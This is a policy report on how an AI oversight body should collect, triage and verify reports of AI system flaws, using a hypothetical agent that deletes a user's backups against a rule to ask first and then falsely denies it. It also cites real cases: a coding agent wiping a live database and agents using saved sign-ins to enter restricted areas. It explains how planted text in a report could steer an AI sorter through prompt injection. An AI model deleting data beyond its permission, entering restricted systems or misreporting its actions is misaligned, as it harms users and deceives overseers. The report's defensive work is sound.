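A report should give the number of tries so that staff know how many times they may have to repeat the test. Longpre and Appel recommend that reports state how often the bad output appears for the relevant prompts. If the agent in the example misbehaves in 15% of runs, an official who repeats the test five times has a 44% chance of seeing no misbehavior. Without the figure of 3 in 20, the official might conclude that the researcher was mistaken. The reporter should also count the runs in which nothing happened, since "it happened three times" could mean three out of three or three out of a thousand.

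The form should separate harm that has happened from harm that could happen. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that it should also separate harm to individuals from harm to society, because flattery or subtle misinformation may do little harm to one person but a great deal across millions of users. FLARE-AI now has a severity scale for each. Reporters can describe what happened to them, but few can estimate the effect on everyone else, so staff should treat the answer about society as a guess.

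The last field in the table should state whether the reporter has told the developer or another authority, whether the flaw is public, and when the reporter intends to publish. Keeping a report secret doesn't protect anyone if instructions for exploiting the flaw are already online.

An optional question about whether other systems have the same problem would also help. Lauren McIlvenny, a security specialist interviewed in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, says that someone who spots a problem in one system isn't checking whether other companies' products share it.

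A report form can ask what caused a flaw, but outside reporters should not have to answer. Researchers in the FLARE-AI consultation doubted that anyone outside a company could tell whether training data, user feedback or hidden instructions had produced a flaw. Insiders may not know either. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause it.

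### Evidence that is illegal to possess

Evidence usually strengthens a report, but possessing or sending child sexual abuse material may be illegal, even for someone who only intends to report it. An image generator's ability to produce such material is a serious flaw, but a reporter who uploads examples through a report form could commit a crime and put the material on the oversight body's own computers. Of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this.

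FLARE-AI's question about such material comes at the start, before the reporter can attach anything. If the reporter answers "yes", the normal submission stops and directions to the proper authorities appear. Child safety experts wanted these warnings to appear for several categories of harm, since one reporter might file a problem under "sexualization" and another might file the same problem under "harms to children". Developers also asked for a final check that the reporter had attached nothing illegal.

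Stopping the submission protects the reporter, but it could leave an oversight body unaware that a model produces this material. Some of the child safety experts proposed splitting the report in two. The reporter sends the prompts and images to a specialist organisation, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the US or the Internet Watch Foundation in the UK, following its instructions. The reporter also sends the general channel a separate report that names the model and the type of risk but contains no images and little or no free text. An oversight body should adopt this approach because it needs to know which model is at fault but can leave the images to people with the authority to handle them.

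Reports about weapons require similar, though milder, caution. A prompt that reliably produces help with a biological weapon is dangerous in itself, and Longpre and colleagues warn that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. The person reporting could give a general description on the form and send the prompt only after staff have arranged a secure way to receive it.

### A two-way anonymous inbox

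Even a good form will miss something that matters in a particular case. Staff can email follow-up questions to a reporter who has given an address, but they usually can't get more information from an anonymous reporter unless the channel lets them send questions back.

A two-way anonymous inbox lets staff ask follow-up questions about a report. When people submit a report, they create a password-protected mailbox without giving a name or email address. They log in later to read and answer any questions staff have left there. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* includes such an inbox for insiders.

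Blueprint for Free Speech's *Statement on the Draft Ordinance* (2023), on German whistleblowing rules, gives the main argument for the extra expense, which is that following up a report often requires asking specific questions. Swiss experience suggests that many people will answer them. In one year, the Swiss Federal Audit Office received 164 tips, about 125 of them anonymous, and exchanged encrypted messages with 86 of the senders, according to Swissinfo. Only about 39 tips came with a name, so at least 47 or so of those exchanges must have been with anonymous reporters. However, many of the tips came from federal employees, and a chatbot user with less at stake may be less likely to log in again.

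BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, warns anonymous reporters that it can't reach them unless they set up a mailbox and check it. An oversight body should therefore put its most important questions on the reporting form and tell reporters when to check for messages.

A conversation does not guarantee a good outcome either. In July 2015, prosecutors received an anonymous tip through a system of this kind about wrongdoing at Commerzialbank Mattersburg, a small Austrian bank, and asked the tipster several questions. The bank collapsed five years later. The government then faced a question in the Austrian Parliament about what the prosecutors had lacked in 2015 and whether the information had been too vague.

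A report about an AI system can expose the reporter in a way that a tip about a bank usually doesn't, because the session number that helps a developer find its logs can also lead it to the reporter's account. The developer may easily identify a researcher who is anonymous to the oversight body. The form should explain this and let the reporter decide whether staff may pass the number on.

### Rescuing a vague report

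Suppose an ordinary user has the same experience with Agent X at work and writes: "The AI deleted my backups and lied about it. Somebody needs to stop this." The message doesn't identify the agent or the date, and staff can't tell whether the user had allowed the deletion. A strict screen would reject the message, even though it describes a real loss and the researcher's report does not.

Staff can recover most of what is missing from a report by asking the reporter a few questions, by email or through the inbox. They should ask for the date and the conversation first, because the developer may delete its records.

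| Follow-up question | The user's answer | What staff learn |
|---|---|---|
| When did this happen, and can you still open the conversation? | 17 November, after lunch; yes, here is a copy | The wording, and a date for finding the logs |
| Which program were you using, and what version does it display? | Agent X on my work laptop, 2.4 | The system, version and access route |
| Had you let it run commands without asking you? | I clicked "allow all" when I installed it | The user may have given broad permission |
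| Did you or your employer give it any rules about deleting files? | Yes, our IT department told it to ask first | The deletion broke an instruction |
| How do you know that the agent deleted the backups? | The folder vanished while it was working | A probable link, which the logs can confirm |
| What did it answer when you asked about them? | That it had removed only temporary files | A false denial, if the logs confirm the deletion |
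| What did you lose, and whom have you told? | Two weeks of work; only our IT department | The harm, and that the developer may not know |

Each of these questions is about something the user saw or did, and none requires technical knowledge. Asking "Was the model misaligned?" would only have produced a guess. Staff should also avoid suggesting the answer they expect. If they asked whether the agent had claimed to have removed only temporary files, an angry user might simply agree.

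The user can't supply a failure rate and shouldn't try to, since repeating the request could destroy more files. The researcher's 20 runs can provide one if staff recognise that the two reports describe the same behaviour. The user would answer "yes" to FLARE-AI's question about harm and the researcher would answer "no", so the form would classify the user's report as an incident and the researcher's as a hazard or vulnerability. Staff who search only one type of report would miss the match, so they also need to search by system, version and behaviour.

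## Screening reports and ranking them by urgency

Staff can connect the two reports about Agent X only if both pass a first reading. A body that receives thousands of reports can't ask every sender seven follow-up questions. It has to screen the reports by having a person or a program read each one briefly and decide whether it deserves more time.

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 reports describe a serious danger, and a screen catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It flags 18 serious reports and 98 others, 116 in all, and misses two serious ones. Fewer than one in six flags is right, though many people would expect nine in ten. The other reports outnumber the serious ones by 49 to one, so a small error rate produces many false alarms. If only two reports in 1,000 were serious, the same screen would flag about 102, of which at most two would be serious.

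A second reader with the same error rates could cut the 116 reports to about 26, 16 of them serious, but would miss two serious reports that the first reader caught. This works only if the two readers make different mistakes. If both distrust bad spelling, for example, the second reading adds very little.

The first reader should therefore judge how serious the harm would be if the report were true, and whether staff could check any of it. The vague message about deleted backups passes both tests, because the user lost work and staff could resolve most doubts with a copy of the conversation.

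### What high volume does to a reporting channel

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in the year to September 2025. Two people sent about 12,000 of them, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before.

Staff who read tips in order of arrival would give those two people 44% of their attention. It would be fairer to read one report from each sender before reading a second from anyone. The SEC can bar people from its reward programme for making three or more frivolous claims for money, and it barred five people that year. But sending thousands of useless tips doesn't trigger that rule. Banning persistent senders would be risky because some are right, as was the analyst who repeatedly warned the SEC about Bernard Madoff's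 fraud.

Curl, a free program for transferring data, has perhaps 30 billion installations, on devices from phones to cars. In 2019 the project began a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting security flaws, and for years more than 15% of submissions described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%. In *The pressure* and earlier posts on the same blog, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, blames much of the decline on "AI slop", meaning reports that AI models had largely made up. A slide in Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) shows one that named a nonexistent function and described a crash that never happened.

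Stenberg ended the rewards on 31 January 2026, and reports slowed at first. In March the project went back to its old reporting platform, still without rewards. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, but the invented ones had almost disappeared and the share describing real vulnerabilities had recovered to 15 or 16%.

Better AI models, rather than the end of the rewards, are probably the main cause of the better quality. Developers from more than 20 other projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. Posting as bagder, he told someone who asked that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed", which is a slight overstatement, since he had just withdrawn the money and switched platforms twice. Rewards may not explain the original flood of reports either, because Ruby, Node and Rails also paid for reports and had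 no meaningful increase over the same period.

The improvement did not make the work easier. Stenberg's weekly note of 24 October 2026 put the rate at about ten new reports a day for several days. A year earlier, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), the team received three or four a week and usually replied within an hour. Staff can dismiss an invented report once they find that the function it describes doesn't exist, but an accurate report about a trivial fault takes hours or days to assess. Stenberg's slides note that better reports take longer.

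Asking senders for a short summary in their own words, as curl's disclosure policy does, is more sensible than refusing machine-written reports, because it saves reading time without excluding anyone. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that curl received hundreds of reports over a few months and that AI had played some part in every one. Refusing machine-written reports would have meant rejecting all of them, including those that described real vulnerabilities.

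Curl also tried refusing all vulnerability reports for the whole of July 2026, and the maintainers came back rested. One person emailed a report anyway, and Stenberg ignored it. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg calls the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while, but says he doesn't yet know whether attackers gained from it. Curl could take that risk because serious flaws in it are rare; its last high-severity one dates from October 2023. An AI oversight body could not take the same risk, since one that closed that July would have been closed during the attack on Hugging Face.

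### Merging duplicates

When several people run the same AI tools on the same product, they find the same flaws. Merging their reports into one case is the easiest way to handle a high volume of reports, and it loses little information if staff keep the originals attached. A duplicate may contain the only complete log, or show that the flaw has now hurt someone.

Staff should rank the merged case by its most serious credible report, not its first. They should also be careful about counting duplicates as separate confirmations. Reports from ten users who each lost files are strong evidence, but ten people who gave the same program the same task may have repeated a single error, or one person may have sent all ten reports from different email addresses.

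### Trusted reporters

Another remedy is to read reports from reliable senders first. The EU's law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, does this with "trusted flaggers". National regulators give this status to organisations that have expertise in a type of illegal content, are independent of the platforms and report accurately. Platforms must give these organisations' notices priority and decide on them without undue delay, as Radel-Cormann explains in *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (2026).

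Trusted flagger status under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gets a notice read sooner, but platforms must still verify that the content is illegal, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission seeks contributions on draft guidelines on trusted flaggers under DSA*. Regulators can also suspend or withdraw the status. An AI oversight body should likewise verify reports from trusted sources and be able to suspend or withdraw their status, since even a good researcher is sometimes wrong.

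For *There is literally zero funding*, Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed people at seven of these organisations. One had spent more than 200 staff hours on its application, which took six or seven months. The work brought no extra money, and some platforms let flaggers report only 10 or 20 links at a time. Flaggers also had to stay within the subjects regulators approved. Sekwenz and colleagues conclude that only some causes will get a representative.

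Seven organisations are a small sample, and the researchers did not interview platforms or regulators. Still, the problem with approved subjects would probably be worse for AI. Regulators can list the main kinds of illegal content in advance, but they might not think to include a category for an AI agent that deletes backups and denies it.

Choosing who gets trusted flagger status is also political. Regulators had appointed 90 trusted flaggers in 22 EU countries by 6 November 2026, Jahangir reports in *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (2026). The European Commission now wants Frontex, the EU's border agency, to seek the status, and 28 rights organisations have asked the Commission to withdraw the proposal. An AI oversight body would face similar arguments over whether to trust a police force, or a rival developer with expertise and a commercial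 motive.

A simpler design would not require an application. Staff would record whether each sender's past reports held up, and senders with a good record would move forward in the queue when they reported on similar subjects. Anonymous reporters could build a record too, under a fixed pseudonym. Newcomers would always wait, so the body should reserve part of its reading time, perhaps a third, for senders it has never heard from, such as a company under attack for the first time.

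### Sorting with AI

An AI model can read 10,000 reports overnight, translate them, find missing fields and flag possible duplicates. Judging how serious the reports are is harder. The best evidence in curl's experience comes from Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects, which emailed curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once in November 2026.

| Curl's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
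| Real vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug with no real security risk | 36 |
| Not even a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

In the last case, curl's code was already correct, and the suggested fix would have created the vulnerability the report warned about. Of the 45 findings, 41 identified something worth fixing, but only 11% deserved the label "vulnerability". *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the reports as high quality but far too eager.

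This wasn't a clean test of sorting, because the scanner's job was to find flaws and curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg says elsewhere that human reporters are bad at judging severity too. But an AI sorter that also overrated severity would fill the urgent queue with trivial reports, which is the base-rate problem again.

Using AI to sort reports also gives people a way to manipulate the sorting. A report can contain text that the sorting model treats as an instruction, such as "file this as a duplicate". Security researchers call this prompt injection. Most senders have no reason to want their own reports ignored, but an attacker who expects a victim to report might leave such a sentence in the files the victim will attach.

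AI oversight bodies are unusually exposed because many honest reports include prompts that made another model misbehave. A prompt pasted in as evidence could make the sorter misbehave too, especially if the sorter runs on the model that the report is about. Even ordinary logs can mislead the sorter. In the backup example, the evidence includes the agent's claim that it removed only temporary files, and the sorter could treat that claim as fact.

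A body can limit the damage by restricting what the sorter can do. The sorter should choose from a few fixed labels and have no power to send messages, open other files or close a case. It may move a report up the queue, but only a person should reject one. People could still write alarming text to jump the queue, but staff will see those reports and can mark down the senders. The body should also run the sorter on its own computers. Otherwise it could end up sending details of an unfixed flaw to the developer's competitor, or a confidential complaint to the company it is about.

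Staff can measure how often the sorter misses serious reports by mixing in old reports that they already know to be serious, reworded and with some instructions hidden inside. If the sorter ranks 18 of 20 highly, it catches about 90% of them, but with so few test reports the true figure could easily be 75%.

### Why security scores don't fit

Once a report passes the screen, staff must decide how soon to investigate it. Software security already has two widely used methods for ranking flaws. The older, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), scores each flaw from 0 to 10. The basic score depends on how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and how much harm it can do by exposing confidential data, letting someone alter data or stopping the system from working.

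The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a base score of zero to a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm, because the chatbot leaks nothing, alters nothing and keeps running. The latest version of CVSS can record danger to human safety, but only outside the base score.

CVSS also assumes an attacker, and there isn't one when an agent deletes its own user's backups. It has no direct way to record that a behaviour appears in 3 of 20 runs. The basic score leaves out how people use the product, although the same bad medical advice does far more harm in a health app than in a game.

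Even some software developers dislike CVSS. Curl's maintainers discourage people from using it and grade flaws as low, medium, high or critical. But Stenberg concedes in *a CVE dispute* (2026) that these grades are only a rough indication, because the maintainers don't know how others use the program either.

The newer method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), replaces the score with a decision tree. Carnegie Mellon University published it in 2019, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA later made its own version. CISA's analysts answer four questions about a flaw:

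- Are attackers already using it, has someone published a working demonstration, or neither?
- Can an attacker automate the main steps of an attack?
- Does it give an attacker partial or total control of the software?
- How much could it disrupt essential services or hurt the public (low, medium or high)?

Each combination of answers leads to one of four decisions. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" means doing the same while watching the flaw closely. "Attend" means involving supervisors and fixing it sooner than usual. "Act" means involving senior leaders and fixing it as soon as possible.

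For example, for a flaw in hospital software that an attacker can exploit automatically to gain total control, the tree leads to Act if attackers are already using it, and to Attend if nobody is using it and no demonstration is public.

The bioweapon prompt from the discussion of the EU complaint tool has not been used in an attack, and the researcher has kept it private. It gives only partial control of the software, but the possible harm to the public is high. CISA's decision then depends on whether an attacker can automate the attack. If so, the decision is Attend. If not, it is Track, the least urgent of the four. CISA wrote that question for steps such as scanning the internet for vulnerable computers, and it has no clear meaning for a prompt that someone types into a chatbot.

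The tree also leads to Act only if attackers are already using the flaw. That is reasonable for CISA, which faces far more software flaws than anyone could fix at once, most of which are never used in an attack. But it makes no sense to wait for evidence of use when a flaw could contribute to thousands of deaths the first time someone uses it.

SSVC's form is still worth keeping, though an oversight body needs its own questions. Two officials who disagree can see which answer they disagree about, and the result is a decision instead of a number that someone has to interpret.

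### Criteria for AI reports

Six criteria cover most of what matters. The last column applies them to the researcher's report about Agent X.

| Criterion | What makes a report more urgent | Agent X |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Death, injury or an agent that nobody controls | Lost work and a false denial |
| People exposed | Many users on standard settings | Only users who let it run commands without approval |
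| Ease of repetition | An ordinary request triggers the behaviour every time | Ordinary request; 3 of 20 runs |
| Spread across models | Several developers' products do the same | Unknown |
| Reversibility | Nobody can undo the harm | Permanent, unless another copy exists |
| Imminent publication | Instructions for misuse are public or soon will be | The researcher plans to publish in February 2027 |

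Severity, exposure and ease of repetition act more like numbers multiplied together than numbers added, because if any of them is close to zero, so is the harm. Adding up points for each criterion would be a mistake, since a catastrophic flaw in a product that nobody uses would then score about the same as a moderate flaw in a popular one.

Suppose 1,000 people a month ask Agent X to free disk space after turning off command approval. At the observed rate of 3 failures in 20 runs, about 150 of them would lose their backups. Twenty runs are a small sample, so the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%, or roughly 30 to 380 people a month. The number of users is also a guess until the developer supplies usage figures. Still, the estimate is precise enough to rank the case, because it rules out both a handful of victims and tens of thousands.

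The agent's false denial makes the harm harder to reverse, because a person misled by it will keep using the computer and overwrite the missing files, which they might have recovered if they had known to stop.

A flaw's spread across models deserves extra weight because no single company is likely to deal with it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. An oversight body can contact all the developers whose models might be affected. For Agent X, a few tests on two rival products would fill the gap in the table.

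A researcher's plan to publish affects urgency mainly because it sets a deadline. If a harmful prompt will be published on Friday, an investigation that ends the following Monday is nearly useless. For every report, staff should therefore work out when action would stop being useful, and consider that date separately from the size of the danger. Logs can also expire. Asking the developer to preserve them takes a few minutes, so staff should do that before ranking any reports.

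### Ranking by harm prevented per hour

An oversight body runs out of staff time first, so it makes sense to rank reports by how much harm an hour of work is likely to prevent. To estimate this, staff multiply the probability that a report is true by the harm that acting on it would prevent, then divide by the hours needed.

Staff need a unit of harm to compare cases. Let one unit be one person losing two weeks of work, as the Agent X user did. Suppose a carefully documented report alleges that a travel company's chatbot invents refund rights. The report is 90% likely to be true, acting on it would prevent 10 units of harm if true, and handling it would take 20 hours. Another report, anonymous and with few details, alleges that an agent is wiping patient records at small clinics. It is only 5% likely to be true, but acting on it would prevent 1,000 units of harm if true, and handling it would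 take 40 hours.

- **Refund report:** 0.9 × 10 ÷ 20 = 0.45
- **Clinic report:** 0.05 × 1,000 ÷ 40 = 1.25

The clinic report comes first, even though it is almost certainly false. Most people would instinctively start with the better-documented report, and a screen that favors good documentation would also rank that one first.

Staff also don't have to commit all 40 hours at once. Suppose a two-hour call to a few clinics would confirm every true report of this kind and wrongly support 10% of the false ones. Staff would then need the other 38 hours in 14.5% of cases, so the average would fall to about 7.5 hours and the score would rise from 1.25 to about 6.7. For alarming but doubtful reports, a quick first check is usually a far better use of time than either a full investigation or a rejection.

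The harm in the formula is only the harm that the oversight body's own work would prevent. If the developer is about to release a fix, a full investigation adds little, however dangerous the flaw. In the Agent X case, the researcher told the developer on 12 November, but the user still lost backups on 17 November, so the fix had not reached that user. The user's message is also valuable because the oversight body could not have learned this from the researcher's report alone.

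Suppose pressure from the oversight body would bring the fix forward by a month and save 150 people from losing their backups. With complete logs, the researcher's report is perhaps 90% likely to hold up when staff repeat the tests. If the work takes 30 hours, the score is 0.9 × 150 ÷ 30 = 4.5. The Agent X case therefore ranks above the refund report and below the two-hour check on the clinics. It is urgent enough for staff to start within a few days, but it is not an emergency. If the failure rate is only 3%, the score falls to about 0.9, which is still higher than the refund report's.

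### When the numbers are guesses

One objection is that staff would be making these numbers up. Nobody knows whether the clinic report is 5% or 2% likely to be true, and a formula can make a guess look like a measurement. Staff would also have to compare lost files with injuries or invasions of privacy, and they can't use arithmetic to decide how much each should count.

This objection is right about the precision, but staff who refuse to use numbers still have to choose which report to open first, so they make the same guesses without writing them down. Even large errors in these guesses often don't change the order. For example, the clinic report stays ahead of the refund report as long as it is more than 1.8% likely to be true.

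Broad classes are therefore enough. Staff could rate a report as unlikely, possible or likely to be true, place the harm in one of four bands that each cover a tenfold range, and estimate whether the work would take a day, a week or a month. The body should publish its method for comparing different kinds of harm, so that the public can dispute it and individual officials don't have to devise their own for each report.

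A more troubling weakness is that people can exploit the formula by exaggerating. A report claiming that a chatbot will kill a billion people could outrank all others, even at odds of one in a million. Security reporters do tend to inflate their findings. According to Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), curl's team could quickly judge more than 90% of submissions in recent years to be below high severity, and researchers almost never understate a problem. Staff should therefore set the harm band themselves, based on how the report says the harm would happen, and keep claims with no checkable mechanism out of the top band.

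Ordinary users may make the opposite mistake and understate how serious a problem is. A user who gets working instructions for a toxin from a chatbot may not realize they are accurate, and may report only that the chatbot was "a bit creepy". For such reports, someone with the right expertise has to look at the evidence itself.

Some cases shouldn't wait for a calculation. Fixed rules should send a report straight to a duty officer if it credibly describes any of these:

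- an attack by an AI system that is still under way
- an immediate threat to someone's life
- an AI agent that its developer can no longer stop
- instructions for a mass-casualty weapon that are public or will be within days

The first person to read a report should be able to apply these rules without a manager's approval, including at night and at weekends. The rules can't help until someone opens the report, and in the Medicare case almost 36 hours passed before anyone saw OpenAI's email. People will learn which words trigger the emergency route, so the duty officer should spend an hour or two on each report sent that way and return false alarms to the ordinary queue.

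Finally, the body needs to find out which reports it has wrongly rejected. It should give a random sample of rejected reports to someone who didn't make the original decision and doesn't know what it was.

A small audit can make the screen look more reliable than it is. In the example at the start, two of the 884 rejected reports are serious, and a random sample of 100 has only about a 21% chance of including at least one of them. Even if the screen had missed 25 serious reports, a sample of 100 would contain none of them about 5% of the time. Staff should combine results over many months and sample more heavily from rejected reports that would be very serious if true. Under these assumptions, a year of monthly audits would find two or three of the 24 misses, enough to estimate roughly how often the screen fails. Those reports may also show what kinds of serious reports it tends to miss.

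Since late October 2026, curl has also handled reports of low and medium severity in public, labeling each with its verdict. Stenberg writes in *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026) that anyone can dispute a verdict that a report describes no vulnerability, and that the team will reassess it if the argument is convincing. He accepts that handling these reports in public gives attackers a little more time to use the minor flaws.

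An AI oversight body couldn't publish reports that contain private conversations or dangerous prompts. It could still tell each sender why a report was rejected and how to challenge the decision, and publish short anonymous summaries of the other reports. It would also need random audits, because the most persistent senders are the most likely to challenge a rejection, and a user who sent one vague message about lost backups may never write again.

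## Checking whether the reported behaviour is real

Once a report reaches the front of the queue, staff have to find out whether the AI system does what the reporter described. They can reproduce most software bugs by following the reporter's steps. But an AI agent may pass the same test 19 times and delete the backups on the twentieth, so a single test without a failure is much weaker evidence against the report.

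### Why a repeat test may give a different result

Language models usually choose each word partly at random. Developers can turn this randomness off, but the answers still vary. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reran the same models on the same prompts with the randomness off, and only 12% to 58% of the answers matched exactly, depending on the test. Servers process requests in batches, and the mix of requests in a batch slightly changes how the computer rounds its sums, which can change the word the model chooses. Whether the model refused a request changed in only 1.0% to 4.3% of cases.

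An agent takes many steps, so small differences between runs can add up. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) took 152 cases in which an agent running on Claude 4.5 Haiku had done something harmful and ran each one five more times. The harm recurred at least once in 87.5% of the cases, but never in the other 19. Staff who dismissed any report they couldn't reproduce in five runs would have dismissed all 19. Some of those may have been misjudged in the first place, because an AI model decided what counted as harm.

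Harm appeared in 57.6% of the individual runs. If every case had that same failure rate, only about two of the 152 would have shown no harm in five runs. In fact 19 did, which suggests that some failures happen almost every time and others are rare, so staff can't use an average rate to decide how many runs a particular report needs.

Averages over many behaviours are steadier than results for a single behaviour. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) ran 60 agent safety tests three times, and the overall failure rate stayed about the same. In 27 of 30 categories, the number of failures differed by at most one between runs. This is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because each category had only two tests on average.

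A developer can also replace the model behind a product, or edit its hidden instructions, without changing the product's name. Older versions may become unavailable. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) audited six studies of attacks on AI agents. Four did not release the exact text of their attacks and tested a model that its developer has since retired, so nobody can reproduce their figures. Saban had planned to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet for comparison with earlier work, but Anthropic withdrew it first.

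An agent's surroundings also affect its behaviour. In Saban's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ignored malicious instructions in all 140 valid attempts while using a web browser. When Sonnet 4.6 was writing code, one type of malicious instruction worked in all 40 attempts. Both the attacks and the tasks differed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it shows that a good result in one setting proves little about another. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) criticises testers for examining models alone when many problems arise from how models, users and their environment interact. Staff who type the researcher's request about disk space into an ordinary chat window are not testing Agent X, because there are no files for it to delete.

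### What a failed repetition shows

The earlier range of about 3% to 38% for Agent X's true failure rate is a 95% confidence interval, based on the 3 deletions the researcher saw in 20 runs (15%). If the true rate were at the lower end, three or more deletions in 20 runs would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the same is true of three or fewer if the rate were at the upper end.

| True rate of deletion | Chance that 20 runs show nothing | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
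|---|---|---|
| 3% | 54% | 99 |
| 15% | 4% | 19 |
| 38% | Less than 0.01% | 7 |

If deletions occur in 3% of runs, staff who repeat the researcher's whole 20-run test have a 54% chance (0.97^20) of seeing none. They would need 99 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

Suppose staff do 20 runs and the agent behaves perfectly. This result is reasonably consistent with the researcher's. Together, the two tests produced three deletions in 40 runs, and if nothing changed between them, chance alone would put all three in the researcher's half about 12% of the time. The combined rate is 7.5%, with an interval from about 2% to 20%. Staff should lower their estimate of how often the agent fails and keep the case open.

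If staff see no deletions in 33 runs, the probability that chance explains the difference falls below 5%, and after 99 runs it is about 0.4%. By then, the two tests probably differ in some way. The developer may have fixed the agent, the staff's computer may lack a relevant setting, or the researcher's account may be wrong. More runs can't show which of these is true, so staff need to go back to the logs and version history.

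No number of clean runs proves that the rate is zero. Even Saban's 140 attempts without a successful attack are compatible with a true rate of up to 2.6%, and 20 clean runs are compatible with about 17%. The case file should therefore read "not reproduced in 20 runs of version 2.4" instead of "false". A positive result is much easier to interpret, because a single deletion in a properly recorded test proves that the agent can do it.

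### Testing the cause

Reproducing an agent's failure may not show what caused it. To address this, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, built two versions of each incident. One includes the condition given as the cause in the original report. The other, called a matched control, is identical except that it lacks that condition.

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it to change nothing. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work used the same database as the live site. Wang and colleagues rebuilt this setup offline and added a control in which the agent's software tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs.

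They made 108 such rebuilds of 96 incidents and reproduced the harm in 89% of them. Agents based on five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the controls. This is the best evidence so far that staff can test public reports of agent failures. But the system diagnosed and repaired rebuilds that failed, so a single attempt by an official would probably succeed less often.

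In one rebuild, of the Medicare breach, the models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter the portal's restricted area in 14 of 15 runs, and in none of the 30 control runs. This shows that current agents will readily do this. The researchers had no access to OpenAI's logs, so they couldn't tell from the rebuild what the company's agent did in June.

Three of their rules would suit an oversight body. Testers fill gaps in a report with neutral settings and add no pressure or hints, since either could cause the failure being tested for. Each rebuilt scenario is reviewed by someone who didn't build it. A simple program then checks whether harm occurred, because agents sometimes misreport their own actions. For Agent X, the program would check after each run whether the backup folder still exists.

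Staff could test whether Agent X ignores the written instruction to ask before deleting files by running the task with and without that instruction. This takes many more runs than confirming the deletion. If the deletion rate were 15% with the instruction and 30% without it, staff would need about 120 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The cost need not be high. Wang and colleagues spent $3.28 on each rebuild, and rerunning the whole set on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47. Staff time and missing details are likely to be bigger obstacles.

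### Honest mistakes and staged evidence

Some people report a real event but misidentify its cause. According to one headline in Wang and colleagues' collection, an AI agent deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. The Agent X user saw a folder disappear while the agent was working, but a backup program or a colleague in the IT department could have removed it.

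Experts make such mistakes too. Saban's raw results included two successful attacks in a banking test, but Saban later excluded them because the correct account balance had changed during the experiment. Users may also ask a chatbot why it did something and accept the answer, although a model can produce a convincing explanation unrelated to the real cause.

Wang and colleagues compared 253 incident records with the most detailed sources available. They confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76, usually because of a wrong number, date or model name. Sources contradicted only two, and seven remained unconfirmed. AI agents had collected the records, so some of the errors may be the agents' rather than the reporters'. Most of the incidents had also already attracted public attention, and a portal open to everyone will probably receive a larger share of mistaken reports. Still, the figures are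 a good reason to correct a wrong date or model name in a report before deciding whether to reject it.

Some people submit staged evidence. They may edit a screenshot, leave out the instruction that told the chatbot to misbehave, or have an AI model write a plausible log. If staff can reproduce the behaviour on a clean computer, it hardly matters whether the original screenshot was genuine. Rare behaviour is harder to check, because when staff fail to reproduce it, a dishonest reporter can blame bad luck.

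In those cases, staff should compare the reporter's evidence with records the reporter doesn't control, such as the developer's copy of the conversation, which an outsider would struggle to fake. The developer also has an interest in the result, so staff should ask for the complete session, not just the developer's opinion of it. If the developer says it has no record, staff need to know whether the session never existed or the developer deleted the record.

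### What staff need for testing

An oversight body needs people who can build these tests and interpret the results, including specialists it can call on for subjects such as biology. It also needs access to the exact version of the system that the reporter used. If the developer has updated Agent X from version 2.4 to 2.5 by the time staff test it, 20 runs without the reported behaviour could mean that the developer fixed the problem, or that the problem remains but by chance didn't appear in those runs.

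As well as the logs, a request to preserve evidence should cover the model, its hidden instructions, its safety filters and the versions of its tools, because a change to any of these could alter the result. The developer can stop selling the old version as long as staff can still run it.

Staff can do some of this checking without legal powers. An official can buy a subscription and test a public product like any other customer, which also keeps the developer from knowing who is testing. But a subscription gives no access to withdrawn versions, internal models or the developer's records.

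### What the EU and California can demand

The EU's AI Act gives officials one set of powers for general-purpose models and another for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. California's SB 53 gives the state's Office of Emergency Services neither set.

| Power | EU: general-purpose models | EU: systems the AI Office supervises | California: SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Yes | Yes | No |
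| Obtain access for testing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Order a company to keep records | Not mentioned in Articles 91 and 92 | Yes | No |
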